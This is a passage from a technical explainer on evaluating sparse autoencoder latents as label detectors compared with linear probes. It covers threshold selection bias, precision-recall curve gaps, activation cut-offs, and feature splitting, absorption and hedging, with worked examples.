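Lipton and colleagues call the resulting bias a winner's curse, because the threshold that looks best on a small sample often does so by chance. Suppose a useless probe ranks 1,000 validation tokens at random, and 10 of them are positive. There is about a 10% chance that at least one of the top ten is positive, in which case flagging those ten gives an F1 of at least 0.1, five times the score for always predicting "yes". On new data, this threshold would flag about 1% of tokens and find about 1% of the positives.

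In simulations by Lipton and colleagues, tuning usually produced a high threshold that flagged very few examples when the label was rare enough, even with a million examples per run. Flagging everything would have been best for their uninformative classifier.

A shared threshold is tuned on more positives than a separate threshold for each label, so it can do better on new data, even for macro-F1. One compromise is to tune a separate threshold for each label with, say, at least 50 positives in the validation data, and use a shared threshold for the rest. The probabilities need to be calibrated first, or the shared threshold will mean something different for each label.

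### Finding a good latent by luck

The same bias is much stronger when a researcher searches thousands of SAE latents for the one that best detects a label. Suppose 10 of 10,000 test tokens are positive, and an SAE has 16,000 latents that have nothing to do with the label. Each is active on 10 random tokens. If a latent is active on k of the positives, its F1 is

2k / (10 + 10) = k/10

Each latent has about a 1% chance of being active on at least one positive, so about 160 of the 16,000 will have an F1 of 0.1 or more. The chance that a latent is active on exactly two positives, which gives an F1 of 0.2, is about 0.00004. The expected number of such latents is 16,000 × 0.00004 = 0.64, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.64), or 47%. The best latent will therefore almost always have an F1 of at least 0.1, and about half the time it will have at least 0.2. Its expected F1 on new tokens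 is 0.001.

A high F1 is less likely to arise by chance when there are more positives. If 100 of 100,000 tokens are positive and each latent is active on 100 random tokens, the best F1 by chance is usually 0.03. Real latents are not active at random, and those that respond to similar tokens give fewer independent chances of a lucky match. But trying several thresholds for each latent adds more chances.

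This bias can distort a comparison between latents and linear probes. If a researcher trains the probe on separate data but picks the latent by its F1 on the test set, only the latent benefits from luck on the test tokens. This distortion is largest for the rarest labels.

The remedy is to choose the latent and its threshold on a validation set and measure F1 on a separate test set. A linear probe needs a third set to train its weights. The validation and test sets should both have the label's natural prevalence, since a threshold tuned on balanced data will be too low for a rare label. All tokens from one document should go into the same set, or near-copies of the validation tokens may appear in the test set.

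If there are too few positives for a fixed split, cross-validation can use each one for both selection and testing. The researcher chooses the latent and threshold on four fifths of the data, tests them on the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each fifth. Summing TP, FP and FN over the five tests gives the totals for computing a single F1. The chosen latent may differ between rounds, which is a sign that the data don't clearly favour any one latent.

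Other choices, such as the layer, also need to be made on data separate from the data used to report results. Poliakov and Shvai chose both the layer and the threshold on the same predictions that they report, and they acknowledge that this makes their results slightly optimistic. The effect on micro-F1 is probably small, because they compared far fewer options than a search over latents does and their data contain 4,246 positives in total.

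Researchers can also measure the F1 that chance alone would produce by shuffling the label across the tokens, which breaks its connection to the activations, and repeating the whole search. If the best latent for the shuffled label has an F1 of 0.2, then an F1 of 0.2 for the real label is no evidence that the SAE has a latent for it.

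## How does moving the threshold affect a linear probe and an SAE latent?

To trace a precision-recall curve, we sort the test examples from highest score to lowest and lower the threshold past one example at a time. If the example is positive, recall rises, and so does precision unless it is already 1. If the example is negative, recall stays the same and precision falls unless it is already 0. For ten tokens whose labels in sorted order are + − + − − − − + − −, precision starts at 1, falls to 1/2, rises to 2/3, falls to 2/7, rises to 3/8 and ends at 3/10.

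Each distinct score gives one point on the precision-recall curve, and examples with the same score cross the threshold together (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024, *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*). A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of hundreds of numbers, so two tokens almost never get exactly the same score unless their activations are identical. The probe's curve therefore has nearly as many points as there are tokens, and a researcher can choose almost any recall and see the precision at that recall.

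Moving the threshold gives fewer options for an SAE latent than for a linear probe, because the latent's score is exactly 0 on most tokens. Raising the threshold above zero can only remove positive predictions, and lowering it below zero makes every token a positive prediction.

### The recall ceiling

Let R be the share of positives on which the latent is active. If there are n positives, the latent can find at most Rn of them, and the best possible result is to find all of these with no false alarms. In that case

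F1 = 2Rn / (2Rn + (1 − R)n) = 2R / (1 + R)

No threshold at or above zero can do better than this. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tokens are positive, and we test a probe and a latent at several thresholds:

| Classifier | TP | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe, high threshold | 70 | 2 | 0.972 | 0.70 | 0.814 |
| Probe, medium threshold | 90 | 7 | 0.928 | 0.90 | 0.914 |
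| Probe, low threshold | 98 | 33 | 0.748 | 0.98 | 0.848 |
| Latent, above zero | 70 | 10 | 0.875 | 0.70 | 0.778 |
| Latent, higher threshold | 68 | 4 | 0.944 | 0.68 | 0.791 |
| Latent, much higher threshold | 50 | 1 | 0.980 | 0.50 | 0.662 |
| "Yes" to every token | 100 | 9,900 | 0.010 | 1.00 | 0.020 |

A slightly higher threshold helps the latent, because it removes six false alarms and loses only two true positives. But recall is 0.70, so F1 can't exceed 1.4/1.7 = 0.824, even with no false alarms. The probe's F1 is higher than that at both its medium and low thresholds.

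To match the probe's best F1 of 0.914, a latent would have to be active on at least 85 of the 100 positives, because recall can't be lower than the Jaccard index, F1/(2 − F1). A latent active on exactly 85 positives could have at most one false alarm.

The ceiling matters more when avoiding misses is important. The highest possible F-beta is (1 + β²)R / (β² + R), which for this latent gives 0.745 for F2 and 0.921 for F0.5. A latent with a low R can still be a good detector for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

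Always predicting "yes" has an F1 above the latent's ceiling only if the label's prevalence exceeds R. For rare labels this hardly ever happens unless the latent is almost useless.

### The missing part of the curve

The latent's curve has no points between a recall of 0.70 and a recall of 1. Software has to fill this gap to compute the area under the curve, and packages differ in how they do it. Some draw a straight line from the last point where the latent is active to the point where every token is flagged. At a recall of 0.85, halfway across the gap, this line gives a precision of 0.44. But the latent doesn't rank the tokens where it is inactive, so the only way to reach that recall is to flag half of them at random. That would add about 15 true positives and 4,945 false alarms, lowering precision to 0.017.

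Average precision uses steps instead of sloping lines, so it gives almost no credit for the gap. If we use the latent only as an on/off signal, its average precision is

0.70 × 0.875 + 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.616

The same predictions give an area of 0.789 when straight lines join the points and the curve starts at a precision of 1, as it does in several packages.

Chen and colleagues found differences of this size in practice. They built a yes/no classifier for a type of immune cell by sorting 836,148 cells into 29 clusters and predicting "yes" for every cell in one cluster. Ten software tools gave six different areas under the precision-recall curve for this classifier, from 0.416 to 0.684. Joining the points on the curve with straight lines generally gave the highest values, and average precision gave the lowest. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams ranked anywhere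 from first to last depending on the tool and method used.

Chen and colleagues warn that joining the points of a precision-recall curve with straight lines can inflate the area under it for classifiers whose scores take few distinct values. An SAE latent has a similar problem because so many tokens tie at a score of zero. A linear probe has few ties, so straight lines would favour the latent when the two are compared. Because scikit-learn can compute the area with or without straight lines, papers should report which method they used.

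### Three ways to threshold a latent

The simplest rule is to predict "yes" whenever the latent is above zero. This needs no tuning and gives the highest recall the latent can reach, but it counts a barely active latent as a full "yes". That can be a serious problem for latents that are often active. If a latent is active on 10% of tokens and the label holds for 1%, the rule's precision is at most 0.10, even if the latent's strongest activations are all on positives.

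A second rule is to set the threshold at a fraction t of the latent's maximum activation, as Karvonen and colleagues did for board games. They tried ten values of t, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and small values usually worked best. Using fractions makes thresholds comparable across latents with very different scales. But a single extreme example can determine the maximum. If a latent rarely goes above 8 but reaches 40 on one unusual token, t = 0.1 gives a threshold of 4 instead of 0.8. The steps are also coarse, and a good threshold may lie between 0 and 0.1 of the maximum.

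The third rule is to fit a logistic regression with the latent's activation f as its only input:

p = σ(wf + b)

If w is positive, predicting "yes" when p is above 0.5 is the same as predicting "yes" when f is above −b/w. With w = 2 and b = −3, for example, the threshold on f is 1.5. The fit doesn't change the order of the tokens, so a plain threshold on f could produce the same yes/no predictions. But the fit turns activations into probabilities, so the probability threshold can be set at half of the best F1.

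| Rule | Predict "yes" if | What the labels are used to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above zero | f > 0 | nothing |
| Fraction of the maximum | f > t × maximum | t |
| Logistic fit | σ(wf + b) > threshold | w, b and possibly the threshold |

Under all three rules, researchers still need labels to choose the latent itself.

The logistic fit doesn't remove the recall ceiling, because every silent token gets the same probability, σ(b). In the invented example, 30 of the 9,920 silent tokens are positive, so this probability should be about 0.3%. The one exception is when w is negative, because the probe then predicts "yes" when the latent is silent or weak. That can work for a common label but flags nearly every token when the label is rare.

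Researchers still use probes on a single latent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports accuracy, AUC (area under a curve) and F1 for probes on one and five latents.

### Scores from before the ReLU

A latent's score before the ReLU is s = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. The ReLU changes every negative score to 0, so no threshold on its output can separate a token with a score of −0.1 from one with a score of −5. If we apply the threshold to s instead, nearly every token has a distinct score, and we can lower the threshold below zero without flagging every token.

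Suppose 18 of the latent's 30 missed positives have scores between −0.5 and 0, along with 8 negatives. Lowering the threshold to −0.5 then gives 88 true positives and 18 false alarms. Recall rises from 0.70 to 0.88 and F1 from 0.778 to 0.854, which is above 0.824, the highest F1 possible at the old recall.

Real latents may not behave this well. The SAE's reconstruction is the same whether a score is −0.1 or −5, so training does not directly optimize the order of scores below zero. Those scores may still contain useful information, since the same weights produce the scores above and below zero.

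In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used these earlier values, called pre-activations, to test whether SAEs had learned properties one would expect them to learn. They collected 61 yes/no datasets on properties such as a text's language or sentiment. For each dataset, they fitted a separate logistic regression to each latent's pre-activation and kept the latent with the lowest log loss, the quantity that logistic regression minimises. Each fit had only two free numbers, w and b, because SAE training had already fixed the latent's direction.

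The best single latents did substantially better than the best single entries of the network's activation vector. In an SAE for GPT-4, the scores improved during training, although the SAE was trained without labels. But a single entry is a much weaker baseline than a linear probe, which can combine all the entries. The results also can't be converted to F1, because log loss measures the quality of the probabilities and doesn't use a threshold. Gao and colleagues call the measure quite noisy and note that it relies on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

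Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) adapted this test in *SPARC*, which trains SAEs with shared latents for several image and text models. They used 432 Open Images labels, each with at least 50 positives, but fitted the logistic regression to the activations after the SAE had set most of them to zero. Their main method's average loss was between 0.535 and 0.565, depending on the model, compared with 0.693 for guessing on balanced data.

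If a latent were used only as an on/off signal, had no false alarms and were active on 39% of the positives, its loss on balanced data would be about 0.535. A latent with higher recall and some false alarms could have the same loss. In both cases, this test assigns the same probability to every image on which the latent is inactive, whereas Gao and colleagues could still rank such inputs. The losses from the two studies therefore measure slightly different things, even apart from the different data.

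The activations after the cut-off are the right ones to use for studying what it means when a latent is active, because the SAE uses only these to rebuild x. Pre-activations can be used to test how well the latent's direction separates positives from negatives, but a high F1 from them doesn't show that the latent is active on the positives.

### Where JumpReLU and TopK place the cut-off

A basic SAE puts the cut-off at zero, which can be too low. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a latent whose pre-activation is high when its feature is present. When the feature is absent, the pre-activation is low but not always negative, so ReLU lets through many small false positives. Training could remove them by lowering the constant bᵢ, but this would also shrink the correct activations. If the false positives go up to 1, lowering bᵢ by 1 removes them but also reduces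 a correct activation of 3 to 2, which makes the reconstruction worse.

Their solution, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold θ:

JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

With θ = 1, the false positives disappear and the activation of 3 stays at 3. As a yes/no classifier, this latent is identical to the one with the lower bᵢ, since both are active when the original score is above 1. But unlike lowering bᵢ, raising θ removes false positives without making the remaining activations less accurate.

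The SAE learns θ during training, from a loss that adds a price λ for every active latent. If θ goes up slightly, the latent falls silent on inputs with scores just above the old threshold. This saves λ for each of them but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Training pushes θ towards the point where the two effects balance:

average increase in reconstruction error from silencing the latent at s = θ = λ

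Rajamanoharan and colleagues set a latent's threshold θ by how much a marginal activation contributes to the reconstruction, without reference to any label. F1 for a label is highest when tokens at the threshold have a probability of being positive equal to half that F1. The two thresholds may be far apart. If θ is too high for a label, the latent misses positives that an evaluator can recover only from the pre-activations.

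TopK, the method in the OpenAI study, keeps the k largest latents for each token and sets the others to zero. Gao and colleagues point out that, without the encoder's constant terms, this amounts to a JumpReLU whose threshold changes from token to token so that exactly k latents are active. Whether a latent is active therefore depends on its competitors. Here is an invented case with k = 2:

| Token | Score of the "starts with S" latent | Scores of two other latents | "Starts with S" latent after TopK |
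| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2.0 | 1.5, 0.4 | 2.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 3.1, 2.6 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.8, 0.3 | 1.0 |

Under TopK, token B has the highest score for "starts with S" but ranks below the other two tokens because two other latents score even higher on it. ReLU and JumpReLU never reverse the order of two tokens. With TopK, using pre-activations can therefore change where the active tokens rank, as well as restore an order among the inactive ones.

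Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, replace a fixed number of active latents per token with an average of k. BatchTopK does this by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n tokens. In one of their SAEs, some tokens had a single active latent and others more than 80. During training, whether a latent is active on one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. To remove this dependence after training, Bussmann and colleagues record the smallest positive activation in each of many batches and use the average as a fixed threshold for every latent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also trains with BatchTopK and then switches to a fixed threshold. An evaluator needs to make this switch before computing precision and recall, or the predictions for a token could change with the other tokens in the batch.

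A threshold shared by all latents may suit some better than others. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) see no reason why every latent should have the same threshold. They suspect that the shared threshold is part of why BatchTopK SAEs did worse than JumpReLU SAEs in their probing tests when many latents were active. An evaluator can still set a separate threshold for each latent when using it as a detector, but needs the pre-activations to set one below the shared threshold.

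### The threshold and L0 are separate controls

Raising the thresholds of a trained SAE makes its latents active less often, and so does training a new SAE with a lower L0. Changing a threshold only moves the cut-off along the direction the latent has already learned, but training with a different L0 can change that direction.

Gao and colleagues changed the threshold after training by replacing the SAE's activation function with TopK for a different k, or with a JumpReLU at a fixed threshold, and measured the reconstruction error. For SAEs trained with TopK, allowing slightly more active latents than in training still improved reconstruction, but allowing many more made it substantially worse. For SAEs trained with ReLU, it was sometimes better to train with a low sparsity penalty and raise the threshold later than to train with a high penalty. These tests measured reconstruction, so they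 don't show how F1 changes. A researcher who only wants to detect a label can lower one latent's threshold without affecting the SAE's reconstruction.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show how L0 changes what a latent detects, using artificial data with known features. Their smallest test had five features, each present in 40% of the inputs, so each input contained two on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE trained with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on part of the first feature's direction. When they made the first feature tend to be absent whenever another was present, the four latents took on a negative part of its direction instead.

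If a latent for feature 2 has absorbed part of feature 1's direction, it will also activate on feature 1. Raising its threshold may remove these false positives, but it also removes the weaker true positives, because the latent scores some inputs that have only feature 1 above some that have feature 2.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also ran a larger test with 50 features, of which an average of 11 were present at a time. They moved L0 gradually to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps and kept it there for the last 5,000. SAEs that started with an L0 of 20 still learned the correct features, but those that started at 2 ended up with many incorrect ones. If the wrong L0 can leave a latent pointing in the wrong direction even after further training at the correct L0, an evaluator can't correct that direction by moving the threshold.

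## Why do SAE latents miss cases that a linear probe catches?

An SAE latent often fails to activate on positives that a linear probe classifies correctly from the same activations. Chanin and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on why. They compared probes with latents at identifying the first letter of words, and traced some of the latents' misses to other latents in the same SAE.

### The first-letter study

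Chanin and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on it. They tested the SAEs that reconstruct the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and that have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. They used tokens containing only English letters, with or without a leading space, and prompted the model for each token's first letter after a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T". They recorded the activations at the token, trained a logistic regression probe for each of the 26 letters on 80% of the tokens, and tested on the other 20%.

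They compared each probe with the latent closest to it by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer to the probe than the rest. Choosing the latent by training probes on single latents instead gave nearly identical F1 scores, so a poor choice of latent probably doesn't explain the results.

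No SAE matched the mean F1 of the linear probes. Latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and the reverse in SAEs with a high L0. Mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in layers 0 to 12, and about 50 to 100 in layers 13 to 25.

Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these ranges as the best L0, because the pattern differs between letters. Rare letters such as z had their highest F1 at the lowest L0, while others peaked at an L0 of around 30 to 50. This is likely because false alarms lower precision more when a label is rare. A sparser SAE may lose some recall on z but still have a higher F1 because it raises fewer false alarms.

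### Feature splitting

One latent may cover only part of a label. In a layer 0 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, Chanin and colleagues found two latents that matched the linear probe for the letter L. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on tokens that start with capital "L". If each covered half of the L tokens, neither could have a recall above 0.5 or an F1 above 0.667.

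In feature splitting, several narrower latents share a concept that a smaller SAE might represent with one. For example, there may be one latent for capital letters and another for lowercase letters. This isn't necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and interpret, and a researcher may even prefer to have them separate.

To detect splitting, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probes, which are linear probes that may use only k latents. They fitted a logistic regression to all the latents, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, then trained an ordinary probe on the k latents with the largest weights. If adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split.

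For L, F1 rose by about 0.08 when Chanin and colleagues used two latents instead of one, and by less than 0.01 for each latent after that. For N, each added latent raised F1 by less than 0.01. They think any cut-off between 0.01 and 0.05 would work. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

The test doesn't detect latents for single words. Suppose a latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.80, and a second latent fires on another 2% of the positives. F1 rises only from 0.889 to 0.901, so the second latent doesn't count as a split. But an SAE can have many such latents, and together they may account for a large share of the misses.

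### Feature absorption

In a layer 3 SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to detect words that start with S. Its F1 is 0.81, so its precision and recall are both at least 0.68. But it does not activate on the token "short", which the probe classifies correctly and the model can spell. Latent 1085 activates on this token instead, as it does on variants such as "SHORT".

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. A general latent does not activate on some positives because a more specific latent represents the concept there. Someone who looked only at examples where latent 6510 is active would see a precise detector for S and not notice the positives it misses.

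Latent 1085 carries some information about S. Its decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, but its activation on "short" is about five times the main latent's typical activation. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction as the main latent does on other words.

To find out whether the model uses this information, Chanin and colleagues ablated individual latents, setting a latent's activation to zero and measuring the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its mean score for the other 25. Ablating latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085's decoder column and repeated the ablation, the latent no longer had a significant effect. Its effect on spelling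 therefore came from the "starts with S" direction and not from the rest of what it represents about "short".

### How do researchers measure absorption?

Chanin and colleagues turned this test into an absorption rate for each letter:

1. Use k-sparse probes to find the letter's main latents, including any splits.
2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
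3. Estimate the effect of ablating each active latent on those tokens, using a faster approximation based on gradients.
4. Count a token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of positives that the linear probe finds. For example, if the probe finds 1,000 S words, the main latents do not activate on 150 of them, and 90 of those 150 pass the test for absorption, the rate is 9%. The other 60 misses either have another cause or are cases of absorption that the test was too strict to detect.

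Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language model SAE they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Some of the Llama SAEs were TopK SAEs, so the problem isn't confined to one design.

They consider their rate a conservative estimate because it excludes cases where several latents absorb the concept together, or where a main latent is still weakly active. The measurement also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating latents at the word has little effect. They chose the cut-offs by inspecting examples, although they report that a required lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work as well as 1.0.

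Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations for SAEs, extended the measure after manual inspection revealed absorption that the original had missed. Their version also detects partial absorption and cases where several latents share the concept, and it works at every layer. Chanin and colleagues had already described how to do this without ablation. One computes how much of the activation vector's projection onto the probe direction p comes from latent i:

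share = fᵢ (dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder column. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a score of this kind for full absorption. It requires all main latents to be silent and the largest contributor to account for at least 40% of the projection, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.025.

These scores are faster to compute but don't provide the causal evidence, because a latent can add to the probe's direction without the model using that direction to spell. It is also unclear how noisy the scores are. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures but left out absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

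### Why does training favour absorption?

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in artificial data with four features, each a fixed direction in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each. They then made one feature, the child, occur only with another, the parent, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". With this change, the parent's latent stopped activating whenever the child was present.

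The parent occurred in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so the parent's latent was active on the remaining 20%. As a detector of the parent, the latent had a precision of 1, a recall of 0.20/0.25 = 0.80 and an F1 of 1.6/1.8 = 0.889, the highest F1 possible at that recall.

They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss. Let u be the parent's direction and v the child's, perpendicular to each other and both of length 1. The possible inputs are u (parent only), u + v (both) and 0 (neither). A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

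| | Encoder weights | Decoder column |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parent's latent | u − δv | u |
| Child's latent | v | v + δu |

At δ = 0, each latent represents one feature. As δ grows, the encoder of the parent's latent subtracts more of the child, and the child's decoder column includes more of the parent. With no constant terms, the activations are:

| Input | Parent's latent | Child's latent | Reconstruction | Total activity |
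| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 1 | 0 | u | 1 |
| u + v | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)u + (v + δu) = u + v | 2 − δ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, but total activity on u + v falls from 2 to 1 as δ rises. If a share a of inputs contains only the parent and a share b contains both, the average activity is

a + (2 − δ)b

This falls by b for each unit of δ. With a = 0.20 and b = 0.05, it falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. Since the loss penalizes activity and the reconstruction error stays at zero, full absorption has the lowest loss in this family of solutions.

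The child's decoder column gets longer as δ grows, but the result doesn't depend on this. If we fix its length at 1, the child's latent must have an activation of √(1 + δ²) to compensate. Total activity on u + v is then 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1.

The proof shows that absorption gives a lower loss than the clean solution, but not that training must lead to it. In the experiments with artificial data, training did lead to absorption. Chanin and colleagues also found a clear absorption pattern in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no penalty on activity but limits how many latents can be active. Absorption lets another latent be active within that limit, which can improve the reconstruction.

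A linear probe with weights u doesn't have this problem, because it scores 1 on both u and u + v. Under full absorption, the parent's latent scores 0 on u + v even before the ReLU. It also scores 0 on an input with neither feature, so here a threshold below zero on the pre-activations wouldn't separate the absorbed positives from such inputs.

The saving from absorption is proportional to b, the share of inputs with both features, so it is largest for common words. If real SAEs absorb common words more often, a latent's recall could be lower on ordinary text than on a list that counts each token once.

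### Partial absorption

So far, every feature had the same strength whenever it was present. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent usually stayed weakly active alongside the child's:

| Parent's strength | Child's strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
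| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These results fit the proof with δ = 0.78. When the child is present, the parent's latent activates at the parent's strength minus 0.78, or at 0 if that is negative. The child's latent activates at close to √(1 + 0.78²) = 1.27. Full absorption now causes reconstruction error because the child's latent always adds the same amount of the parent. That amount is too much when the parent is weak, and the parent's latent can't subtract the excess.

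Partial absorption reduces recall only if the threshold is high enough to exclude the weak activations. Suppose the parent's strength is always 1, δ is 0.78 and the two features are as common as before. The parent's latent activates at 0.22 on inputs with both features, so a threshold of zero gives a recall of 1. A threshold of 0.3 misses all of these inputs, which lowers recall to 0.80 and F1 to 0.889, the same as under full absorption.

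A study that sets thresholds at a fraction of a latent's maximum may therefore find lower recall than one that counts any nonzero activation as a "yes". The learned threshold in JumpReLU SAEs, such as those in Gemma Scope, can also lower recall. If that threshold is above 0.22 in this example, the latent's activation is zero on the absorbed inputs, and partial absorption looks like full absorption.

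Partial absorption also occurs when the child sometimes appears without the parent. Chanin and colleagues let this happen in 5% of the child's occurrences, and the parent latent's activation still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was present. Absorption was weaker here because the child's latent wrongly added some of the parent to the reconstruction whenever the child appeared alone.

### Was the concept ever one latent?

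Absorption requires another latent to carry the concept on the missed tokens, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports SAEs in which no latent carries it there. For each letter, the researchers started with the latent that best matched a linear probe. They then added up to ten others from the 20 best-matching latents, each only if it raised the group's F1 by more than 0.03.

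In ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50, these groups were active on only 9% to 70% of a letter's tokens, and no other latent absorbed the rest. The researchers conclude that these SAEs have no latent that represents the letter. They did find absorption in other SAEs, with more in wider and sparser ones. Low recall in a sparse SAE is therefore not enough to show absorption, and a researcher has to check which latents are active on the missed tokens.

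The label may also not match a single feature in the model. Chanin suggests that the model might represent "is letter L" as "is capital L or is lowercase L". He builds this assumption into his tests on synthetic data but doesn't test it in a language model. The separate latents for "L" and "l" in the first-letter study are consistent with it, although they could also be a product of SAE training.

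A linear probe can easily handle such a label by adding the directions for capital and lowercase L in its weights. A latent that represents only one of them will miss cases of the other, even if it matches the model's own feature perfectly. The low recall then comes from a mismatch between the researcher's label and the model's features, and a better SAE wouldn't necessarily raise it.

### Feature hedging

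Latents can also do worse because they mix several features, which can happen when an SAE is trained with too low an L0. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that this also happens when an SAE has too few latents to represent every feature and some features are correlated. They call it hedging because a latent that should represent one feature includes some of another, which reduces the average reconstruction error.

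Their simplest example is an SAE with one latent and two features. The parent occurs in 25% of inputs, and the child occurs in a fifth of those and never alone. The latent learned a direction that contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. We can check this by finding the single direction that reconstructs the inputs best. If constant terms are ignored, it is the leading eigenvector of the matrix

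[0.25 0.05]
[0.05 0.05]

where the entries are the shares of inputs with the parent, both features and the child. This eigenvector has 0.24 of the child for each unit of the parent. Raising the price on activity didn't help, because the child never occurs alone, so adding it doesn't make the latent active more often.

If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. Its score is then lower on positives that happen to contain the second feature, and a threshold above zero may miss them. Hedging and absorption differ in several ways:

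| | Absorption | Hedging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | pressure for few active latents | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | one implies the other | any correlation |
| Does each feature have its own latent? | yes | no, one feature lacks a latent |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | different | about the same |
| Gets worse in | wider SAEs | narrower SAEs |

One experiment measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's decoder column should change along the new latent's direction. This change was much larger in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even with 65,536 latents it was larger than the change along random directions.

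This is good evidence that hedging occurs in real SAEs, but it doesn't show how many positives they miss as a result. Chanin and colleagues only suspect that hedging is a main reason SAEs do worse than supervised methods. If they are right, making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption would replace errors from absorption with errors from hedging.

### Do Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption?

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the training loss to discourage absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct x on their own, and so must the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and the full set. Apart from a small extra term, the loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors:

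loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 and the latent for "short" comes later. If the S latent doesn't activate on "short", the smallest group can't reconstruct the S direction there. In the proof's notation, the parent's latent alone reconstructs u + v as (1 − δ)u, with a squared error of 1 + δ², so absorption now adds δ² to the error. If we also add a penalty λ for activity in both the small and the full group, the loss is lowest at δ = λ, so there is almost no absorption when λ is small. This doesn't prevent absorption between two latents that are both in the smallest group.

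On Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per letter on average, instead of three. Its reconstruction explained 70% of the variance in the activations, slightly less than BatchTopK's 72%, and training took about 50% longer.

Variations on the design support the explanation. Absorption got worse when Bussmann and colleagues gave less weight to the errors of the smaller groups, and when they used three groups instead of five. With ten groups, absorption improved slightly, but the reconstruction was less useful to the language model.

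In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared seven types of SAE, and the Matryoshka type had the best absorption scores. As the number of latents grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, absorption became clearly worse in all the other types but only slightly worse in Matryoshka SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption. They caution that results on the smaller model Pythia-160M looked quite different, perhaps because it represents spelling less well.

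Less absorption should mean better recall, but the difference between absorption scores of 0.05 and 0.49 isn't a difference in recall, because the SAEBench evaluations Bussmann and colleagues used can count absorption even when a latent is still weakly active. They did find that single latents from Matryoshka SAEs consistently beat those from BatchTopK SAEs on 35 yes/no text classification tasks. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) also reports the best probing scores for Matryoshka SAEs on synthetic data. But in the chess and Othello models, Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage, and Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse at a high L0.

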